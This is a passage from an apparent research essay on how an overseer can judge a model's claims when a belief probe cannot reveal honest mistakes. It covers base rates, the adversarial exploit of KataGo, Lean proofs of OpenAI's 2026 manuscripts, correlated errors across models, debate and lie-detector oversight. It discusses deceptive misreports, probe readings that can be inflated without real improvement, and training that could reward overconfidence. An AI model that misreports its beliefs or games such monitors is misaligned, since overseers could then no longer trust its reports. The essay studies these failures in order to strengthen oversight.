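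Independent readings from a less accurate probe would bring the claim closer to the same 94 per cent but never past it, just as adding probes doesn't lower the belief-error floor.

The result therefore depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, and the model's average error rate may be a poor guide to it. Suppose 95 per cent of the model's claims are true, and the overseer doubts 10 per cent of the true ones and 70 per cent of the false ones. She then doubts 13 per cent of all claims, made up of 9.5 points that are true and 3.5 that are false, so about 27 per cent of the claims she doubts are false. If she knows too little to doubt false claims more often than true ones, that share stays at 5 per cent. An overseer with some expertise therefore has to measure calibration on the claims she disputes, and she will have few of those with known answers.

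### Approving one plan among many

The problem is worse when people use a model to search for something rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible plans would succeed, and that the model approves 90 per cent of the good plans and 1 per cent of the bad ones. It approves nine good plans and, on average, 9.9 bad ones, so about 52 per cent of the plans it approves will fail.

The model judges almost 99 per cent of the plans correctly, which is excellent by ordinary standards. The probe is perfect, and shows that the model believes each plan it approves will work. Most of the approved plans still fail, because there are 99 bad plans for every good one, and the small share of bad plans that the model approves outnumbers the good plans it finds.

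The same model would look very different on another set of plans:

| Good plans per 1,000 | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Approved plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 52.4% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 91.7% |

Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. An overseer who measured calibration on such a set would find that nearly 99 per cent of approved plans worked. If she then used the model to search through 1,000 plans of which ten were good, less than 48 per cent of the plans it approved would work, even though neither the model nor the probe had become worse. The model could lower its confidence to match if it had an accurate estimate of how rare good plans were in that particular search, but a model that had learned its confidence from balanced examples might not adjust.

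### Picking or rewarding the highest reading

An overseer might choose the plan in which the model has most confidence, rather than accept every approved plan. This tends to favour overestimates. Suppose ten plans each have a 60 per cent chance of success, and the model independently estimates each chance at 50, 60 or 70 per cent with equal probability. Its estimates are right on average, but at least one of the ten will be 70 per cent about 98 per cent of the time, so the highest estimate is almost always too high. Adding more plans makes this more likely.

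A perfectly calibrated model would avoid this problem by accounting for how unreliable its first impressions were and giving all ten plans 60 per cent. Real models are imperfectly calibrated, so picking the highest reading concentrates the overseer's choices where the model is most overconfident. A model may be well calibrated on average but overrate one unusual type of plan. That type would hardly matter in a random sample of plans, but a search for the highest reading could select it nearly every time.

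Rewarding high readings during training could also teach a system that proposes plans to produce the kinds that the model overrates. If the reward changes the model whose beliefs the probe reads, that model could become more optimistic about its plans without the plans improving. That would resemble the "strategic delusion" that Evans and colleagues worry about, and a perfect probe would accurately report the new belief.

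Ordinary training may already push in this direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns a fifth of a mark on average. Their argument is about what models say, so it shows how training might teach a model to sound confident, but not that the model's beliefs also become more confident.

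An experiment in *Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the overseer's problem. The researchers looked in a model's activations, before it began to answer, for its assessment of whether it could solve a problem. They collected 423 mathematics problems that the model solved and 423 that it didn't, matched for length and topic, and fitted probes to the activations at the end of each problem. A linear probe predicted success with 74.4 per cent accuracy, and more complex probes did hardly any better.

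They then changed the activations. If *h* is the original activation and *d* is the probe's direction, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. On hard mathematics problems, this raised the probe's average reading from 0.04 to 0.97. The model's accuracy stayed at 8.4 per cent. Logic puzzles, coding and planning gave similar results.

The experiment by Sanyal and colleagues shows that a reading can rise from almost 0 to almost 1 with no improvement in what it is supposed to predict. Training that rewarded the reading could also raise it without that improvement. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that they changed the model's belief about its chances without changing its ability, but the evidence for a change of belief is weak. Adding *d* to the activations arithmetically raises the score of a probe that uses *d*, whether or not the model's belief changes.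 The probe's labels also recorded whether the model succeeded, so the probe may have learned to recognise difficult problems.

### Confident errors in language models

Models make many of their mistakes with high confidence, so an overseer can't rely on low confidence to reveal them. *Beyond Calibration* found that models were more confident in hallucinated answers than in errors from failures of reasoning or gaps in knowledge. Their average confidence in the hallucinated answers was 0.837 before reasoning and still 0.758 afterwards.

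Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, studied confident errors in nine openly available models. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its right answers. When told to decline questions they couldn't answer, the models were less likely to withhold delusions than other errors. They also tended to reaffirm delusions when asked to reconsider. Training the models to reject their wrong answers worked less well on delusions than on other errors.

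Not all confident errors reflect a false belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly and asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The models then answered some of them wrongly, and gave between 10 and 40 per cent of those wrong answers with high certainty. A perfect belief probe should expose many such errors, because the model gives the right answer in other settings. These errors belong with the unused answers in the earlier classification of mistakes.

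High certainty therefore doesn't show the overseer which kind of error she faces. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate errors that a model makes despite having the right knowledge from those it makes without it. To check this classification, they altered the models' activations to bring out correct answers. This reduced errors in the first group by up to 22 per cent and in the second by less than 8 per cent, as one would expect if the models had little correct knowledge to bring out in the second group. A belief probe fails when a model is certain of a wrong answer and lacks the right knowledge.

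Showing people the model's internal uncertainty doesn't solve this either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) ranked answers by three measures of internal confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. The rewriting didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the paper concludes that models' internal confidence often doesn't reflect their errors.

All of these studies use questions whose answers people already know, because otherwise the researchers couldn't have identified the errors. To observe a superhuman system being confidently wrong, researchers need a subject where the system is far better than people but people can still find out whether its answer was right.

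### A superhuman Go program that misjudged its position

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs have been much stronger than any person for years, but anyone can see who won a game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

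The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo's internal estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when the game is already lost. An overseer reading it would have seen almost complete confidence until it was too late to act.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to analyse their games, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. After they found it, one of them learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo player online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

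KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. With little search, the improved program won all 50 of its games against the original opponent. The researchers then trained their opponent further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved program at 4,096 search steps per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough fixes. They used a later version of KataGo that had practised on more ring positions, another version that they trained for nine rounds against successive attackers, and a new program that they built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained a new attacker against each finished program.

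| Repair | Games won by the new attacker, at 65,536 steps of search per move |
|---|---|
| More practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against attackers | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder, and defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. But none of the repaired programs withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. The variations look much alike to people and are equally easy for them to defend against. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

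### How far a win estimate resembles a belief

KataGo's estimate of who will win has several features of a belief. The program learns it from the results of its practice games rather than from a human judge's approval, and uses it to choose moves. It makes no separate report that could contradict the estimate. Anyone can print the number, so in this respect an overseer of KataGo already has the perfect probe that researchers hope to build for language models.

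But KataGo can't restate its estimate, judge it in a separate turn or apply it to another task, so most tests of belief in a language model have no equivalent here. It is also unclear exactly what the estimate predicts. KataGo learned to make it by playing against itself, so 99 per cent might be a reasonable estimate of its chance against an opponent with the same blind spot. The error would then come partly from treating it as the chance of beating any opponent. A language model's confidence could similarly mislead an overseer if training made it accurate in familiar situations and the overseer relied on it in unfamiliar ones.

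The Go result is therefore good evidence that a model can be superhuman on average and still be extremely confident when it is wrong, and that fixing known examples may not fix the underlying weakness. We can't infer much from it about how often this happens, because the researchers trained a program specifically to find KataGo's mistakes, and ordinary opponents had apparently not exploited this weakness in years of play.

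### Are honest mistakes less dangerous than deception?

One might reply that an overseer who has ruled out deception has dealt with the worst of the problem. A deceptive model can choose falsehoods that she can't check. Honest mistakes aren't chosen this way, and they should become rarer as models become more capable.

For the same number of falsehoods, deception seems considerably more dangerous than honest error. Suppose the overseer can check 90 per cent of a model's claims. If the model makes 100 honest mistakes at random, about ten will be on claims she can't check. A deceptive model could put all 100 falsehoods there. It could also make them support one another and wait until the stakes were high, whereas honest mistakes aren't coordinated. A probe that reliably exposed deception would therefore be very valuable.

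But honest mistakes aren't random either. People find claims hard to check when evidence is scarce or slow to arrive, and models also have less to learn from in those areas. Selecting the plans that the model approves then concentrates the mistakes further. In the earlier example, the model approved 18.9 plans, of which 9.9 were bad. Suppose the overseer reviews them and never rejects a good plan. If she catches 90 per cent of the bad ones, about 10 per cent of the plans she accepts will fail. If she tends to miss the same flaws as the model and catches only 30 per cent, about 44 per cent will fail. Even though nobody has tried to deceive her, the bad plans that pass both reviews are the ones that fall in both her blind spots and the model's.

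A search can therefore select for a model's mistakes even when the model doesn't intend them. KataGo was playing to win, but another program was searching for positions it misjudged. A competitor could run such a search against a model on purpose, and a training process that rewarded high probe readings could do the same by accident.

Evidence is mixed on whether confident mistakes become rarer as models become more capable. Xu and colleagues compared the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on trivia questions. The larger version got 24.7 per cent of them wrong, compared with 39.8 per cent for the smaller one. The table shows how many of the larger version's answers were delusions, or confident mistakes, according to four measures of confidence.

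| Measure of confidence | Share of all answers, 7B | Share of all answers, 72B | Share of errors, 7B | Share of errors, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 8.3% | 5.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 12.8% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| Self-judgement | 19.4% | 17.8% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Stated confidence | 31.0% | 7.4% | 77.8% | 29.8% |

Delusions became rarer on every measure, which supports the reply. But on three of the four measures they made up a larger share of errors, so low confidence became a less useful warning. On a second set of questions, delusions measured by self-judgement rose from 31.0 to 40.7 per cent of all answers. These models date from 2024, and the threshold for a delusion depends on each model's confidence in its right answers, so small differences may not mean much. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested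 were better calibrated, which is more encouraging.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because people are likely to give more capable models more and harder decisions. If the error rate falls from 6 to 1 per cent while the number of decisions grows from 100 to 1,000, the expected number of errors rises from six to ten.

Mistakes matter most when nobody can undo the decision. After KataGo lost, researchers could study the game and retrain the program. An overseer who approves many small, reversible decisions can also learn from failures and revise her estimate of the model's calibration. But if the first failure is permanent, she can't use it to correct the next decision.

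If she compares only expected gains and losses, acting on the contested claim at 80 per cent confidence is worthwhile when the loss from being wrong is less than four times the gain from being right. The reading raises her confidence to 94 per cent, so the loss can be up to about 16 times the gain. That is enough for many ordinary decisions, but not for one where the loss is 100 times the gain, which would require more than 99 per cent confidence.

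A risk that is acceptable for one decision may not be acceptable over a series of them. With a 6 per cent chance of error each time, 12 independent decisions have about a 52 per cent chance of including at least one error. If the errors had a common cause, as KataGo's did, a series would be more likely to contain none, but any that did occur could affect many decisions at once, and the probe would show "believed" for each of them.

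## Adding evidence that does not come from the model

To find the honest mistakes that a belief probe repeats, the overseer needs evidence from a source whose errors have a different cause, such as a proof checker, an experiment or an expert.

### How much a second source helps

Suppose that 10 per cent of the yes-or-no claims on which the output and the probe agree are false, and that a second source confirms 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. The true claims it confirms make up 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the total, and the false claims it confirms make up 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent. The error rate among confirmed claims is therefore 2/74, or 2.7 per cent. If the source confirms 60 per cent of the false claims instead, the rate is 6/78, or 7.7 per cent.

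| Mistakes the source repeats | Source's overall accuracy | Error when it agrees | Claims on which it disagrees | Share of those that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 0% | 28% | 36% |
| 20% | 80% | 2.7% | 26% | 31% |
| 60% | 76% | 7.7% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 74% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Overall accuracy barely distinguishes these sources. The last one confirms true and false claims equally often, so its agreement is worthless even though it is right about 74 per cent of them. The calculation is simplest in odds:

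odds of error after agreement = odds before × (share of mistakes repeated / share of true claims confirmed)

Here the odds before are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 0.2/0.8 gives 1 to 36, which is one error in 37 claims.

An overseer who adds a third source has to measure its error rate on the mistakes that the model and the second source share, because those are the ones that remain after the second source agrees. A near-copy of the second source would repeat nearly all of them, so multiplying by its overall error rate would understate how many mistakes are left.

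To measure how often the second source shares the probe's mistakes, the overseer needs a collection of claims that the model and the probe both got wrong. If the overseer has 50 such claims and the second source makes the same mistake on ten, the true share could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent. The error rate when the probe and the second source agree would then be between about 1.5 and 4.4 per cent.

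### Formal proof

The most independent source of evidence is available mainly for mathematics and software. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes every logical step as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel applies fixed rules and is not trained on human text, so a model's confidence in a bad step does not affect the check. Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

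The share of repeated mistakes should therefore be close to zero for the exact statement that Lean checks. But people care about a claim in ordinary language, which somebody has to translate into Lean. If the model that made the claim also writes the Lean statement, its misunderstanding can survive in the translation. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems written in Lean, relies on careful human review to catch mistranslated statements.

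A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1 is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0, and asked for the argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the correct factors, so someone who saw it pass the check could wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

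Formal proof used to take a great deal of human work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that writing one 166-page research paper in Lean by hand would take 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page. OpenAI's AI did it in 17 hours. The estimate rests on a guess that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, but even if it is ten times too high, writing the paper in Lean by hand would take 13,280 hours. It still takes a lot of work for a person to confirm that the Lean statement means what the paper claims.

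### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs and many don't, so the release allows a useful natural comparison between the two groups.

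A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that all three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

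Three withdrawals are too few to show how much safer the formalised results are. Still, a sign error that spreads to two later papers looks much more like an honest mistake than a misreport. A probe that reads belief would probably have passed all three manuscripts, whereas the kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results that Lean hadn't checked.

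The 42 per cent should also be adjusted downward. The Xena Project, run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, examined 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but an overseer who recorded every manuscript with Lean code as "proved" would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

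The model's earlier proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, has a subtler mismatch. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean code, so the code proves something weaker at that point. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

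Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and a harsh critic of the company, has a more serious complaint about a later result on Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the kernel checked the proof correctly, but the announcement still misled people.

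The release has kept growing, and much of it remains unconfirmed. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked. A number theorist whose work the proof simplifies didn't know whether anyone understood it. On 5 December, IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reported six new papers, about 465 pages in all, with a claimed refutation of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The accompanying Lean proof uses a different argument from the papers and covers only the central claim. No independent mathematician had publicly confirmed the result.

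### Experiments and later outcomes

Most claims have no formal proof, but many have consequences that someone can observe. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F can write consistent recipes, but a cake baked at that temperature will burn. That result does not depend on anything the model has read, so experiments can expose mistakes that models, textbooks and experts all share.

An experiment can help without settling the claim. Suppose a result has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing that result divides the odds of error by three, so a 10 per cent error rate falls to about 3.6 per cent. The overseer should test for a result that people who doubt the claim wouldn't expect. Someone other than the model should preferably design the test, because a model with a false belief may propose an experiment that could never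 reveal the error.

A measurement is also not independent if it can go wrong in the same way as the judgement. In the diamond vault example, a physical test of the diamond would help only if a fake that fooled the camera would fail the test.

Outcomes take time to observe, and luck makes them weaker evidence. Suppose a model is right on only 85 per cent of the claims it holds with 95 per cent confidence. There is still about an 18 per cent chance that 20 of those claims will include no more than one failure, and a calibrated model would average one. The overseer also learns the outcomes only of plans she carries out. Before an irreversible decision, she has to test smaller claims that the plan depends on.

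### Experts on a sample

An expert who works out the answer from separate evidence can catch a model's mistake. But experts and models have often learnt from the same books, and an expert who reads the model's explanation first may be persuaded by it.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a problem from the 1982 SAT, an American college admission test, whose answer key was wrong. Test-takers had to work out how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle of radius 4, but the key gave the more obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. A model that had learnt this common answer would have matched the key, and an overseer would have counted the match as independent confirmation.

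To reduce this risk, experts should answer before they see the model's answer, and some of them should come from a different tradition or use a different method. When experts disagree, their reasons are more useful than a vote.

Expert time is the main cost, and it rises as the work gets harder. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the correctness of research-level proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that after the October release, Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. Another mathematician couldn't follow a paper on one of his favourite problems. If experts can't understand a proof, they can't judge it independently, however much of their time the overseer buys.

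### Another language model

Asking a second model costs almost nothing by comparison. Its errors might be independent of the first model's because another company trained it, on different data and with a different design. But the two models' errors seem to be less independent than one would hope.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and measured how often two of them gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the figure was 60 per cent. If the questions have four options, picking wrong answers at random would give 33 per cent. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture had more strongly correlated errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models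 tend to prefer them.

The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models get wrong. To find the share of the first model's mistakes that the second repeats, the overseer multiplies that figure by the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. If that chance is one half, the second model repeats 30 per cent of the first one's mistakes. On a yes/no question with the same chance, the share would be 50 per cent, because there is only one wrong answer to give.

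Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that two accurate models will agree often just by being right. If the models' accuracies are *p* and *q* and each question has *k* options, models with independent errors would agree at a rate of

expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(*k* − 1)

Their measure of similarity is then

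similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the observed agreement uses the probabilities the models give each option. Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions should agree about 65 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 76 per cent of the time (an illustrative figure), their similarity is about 0.31.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This is a problem for overseers, who most want a second opinion on the most capable models. Ashuach and colleagues later found that two models are usually right or wrong together, which is consistent with this, though their finding includes questions both models got right. None of these studies measured what share of a model's *firmly believed*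 mistakes another model repeats, which is what an overseer with a belief probe needs to know.

A second model's disagreement can be uninformative too. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release. The model labelled one prominent result "a serious hallucination". It may have been correct, but a model that tends to reject surprising results will reject true ones as well, and the overseer can't interpret its verdict without knowing how often it rejects true results.

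Peer prediction is meant to identify the better-informed model without an answer key. Someone who knows that the rolling circle turns four times can also predict that most people will say three, but those people are unlikely to predict an answer of four. Qiu and colleagues would therefore trust whichever model is better at predicting the others. The simple version assumes that the models are honest, start from the same prior beliefs and reason ideally from what they know, and the researchers haven't solved the problem of collusion between models. A probe that is independent of misreports might help with the honesty assumption. It wouldn't help if every model believed the answer was three, because they would all predict one another perfectly.

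### Consistency checks

Contradictions between a model's answers can show that at least one is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr introduced this approach to testing superhuman models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast a sporting record getting worse over time, although records can only improve.

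For example, suppose a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of not happening. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least one of them is off by at least ten points. The rule that they must add up to 100 comes from logic rather than from the model. This check takes only a few extra questions, and an overseer can run it on the probe's readings as well as on the model's outputs.

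Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a claim is true, since a model's false beliefs can be consistent with one another. Suppose that 10 per cent of claims are false, and that 95 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones pass a set of checks. Among the claims that pass, about 7.6 per cent are still false. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding claims to investigate than for approving the rest.

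### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoped that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. The judge only has to understand the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not the whole question.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations verified by a tool, so some of the evidence came from outside the models. However, the debaters had the information they needed, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when both of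 them are mistaken.

Two copies of one model have nearly the same beliefs, so a copy that has to attack a false belief they share will be arguing for a side it believes is wrong. It may miss the decisive objection or dismiss it as weak. Debate can still help by making that copy search for evidence that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The overseer should give weight to any evidence she can check and very little to how convincing the argument sounded. Debate takes more human time than a consistency check because someone has to judge it, but probably less than having experts solve the question from scratch.

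### Where to spend the checks

Letting a detector choose what people review looks like the cheapest plan. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies a method in which a lie detector picks out responses for expensive reviewers during training. With the detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, the share of deception that went undetected fell from 34 per cent for models with 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent for models with 405 billion. The researchers could also remove the expensive reviewers from the final stage of training without a statistically significant rise in deception.

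These are good results for deception, but a working lie detector would not flag an honest mistake, so reviewers would see one only if the detector raised a false alarm. The paper also finds that false alarms can reach impractical levels when the responses differ from the detector's training data. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on honest answers, both right and wrong.

In the earlier example of a thousand claims, the output and a perfect belief probe disagreed on 100 and agreed on 900, of which 90 were false. Adding the second source that repeats 20 per cent of the mistakes gives the overseer three groups to choose from:

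| Claims | Number | Output wrong | Errors found per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and probe disagree | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| They agree, but the second source disagrees | 234 | 72 | 31 |
| All three agree | 666 | 18 | 2.7 |

Reviewing only the first group leaves 90 false answers in the thousand. Reviewing both groups leaves 18, if the reviewers make no mistakes. With a source that repeats 60 per cent of the model's mistakes, reviewing both groups would leave 54.

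I think it would be a mistake to spend nothing on the third group because of the last column, which counts the errors found but leaves out what the overseer learns about the errors she misses.

When all the sources make the same mistake, they agree, so the only way to discover the mistake is to randomly check cases where they agree.

### How many random checks

The rule of thumb for 300 conflict cases also applies here. If 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that *n* checks find no errors when the true error rate is *p*. One error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to 2.1 per cent. Getting the bound below 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 checks without an error.

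In the example, 2.7 per cent of the fully agreed answers are wrong, so checking 300 of them would turn up about eight errors on average, and almost always at least one. This takes little work and can show that the second source is less independent than its developer promised.

The bound applies only to the kind of question in the sample. Suppose 5 per cent of the claims are about drug interactions. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 would show only that the error rate for drug interactions is below about 18 per cent. If drug interactions matter, they need their own 300 checks. A new version of the model also needs a new sample.

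The reviewers' own errors loosen the bound on the error rate. If they miss 30 per cent of false answers at random, finding no errors in 300 checks means the rate is below about 1.4 per cent. If they miss the same false answers as the model, a larger sample will not help. The sample also cannot include questions that nobody knows how to check, so the overseer is still extrapolating to those.

### What to do with each pattern

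The table assumes that the claim has a yes/no answer and that the overseer has measured what share of the model's mistakes the outside evidence repeats. A formal proof of the exact claim deserves far more weight than a second language model's opinion.

| Output and probe | Outside evidence | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Supports them | The claim is true, or all three share a mistake | Accept it for ordinary decisions and include it in the random checks. Before an irreversible decision, get a different kind of evidence |
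| Agree | Contradicts them | An honest mistake, or an error in the outside source | Hold the decision and have an expert find the cause. Add confirmed mistakes to the probe's test set |
| Agree | Missing or inconclusive | The claim is true, or the model holds a false belief | Act only if the loss from the model's usual error rate on such claims is tolerable |
| Disagree | Supports the output | A probe error, or a misreport that happens to be true | Accept the claim on the strength of the outside evidence, and find out why the probe disagreed |
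| Disagree | Supports the probe | A misreport, or a right answer the model didn't use | Reject the output and review the model's other answers from the same setting |
| Disagree | Missing or inconclusive | A misreport or a probe error | Don't rely on either. Ask the question neutrally and send the case for review |
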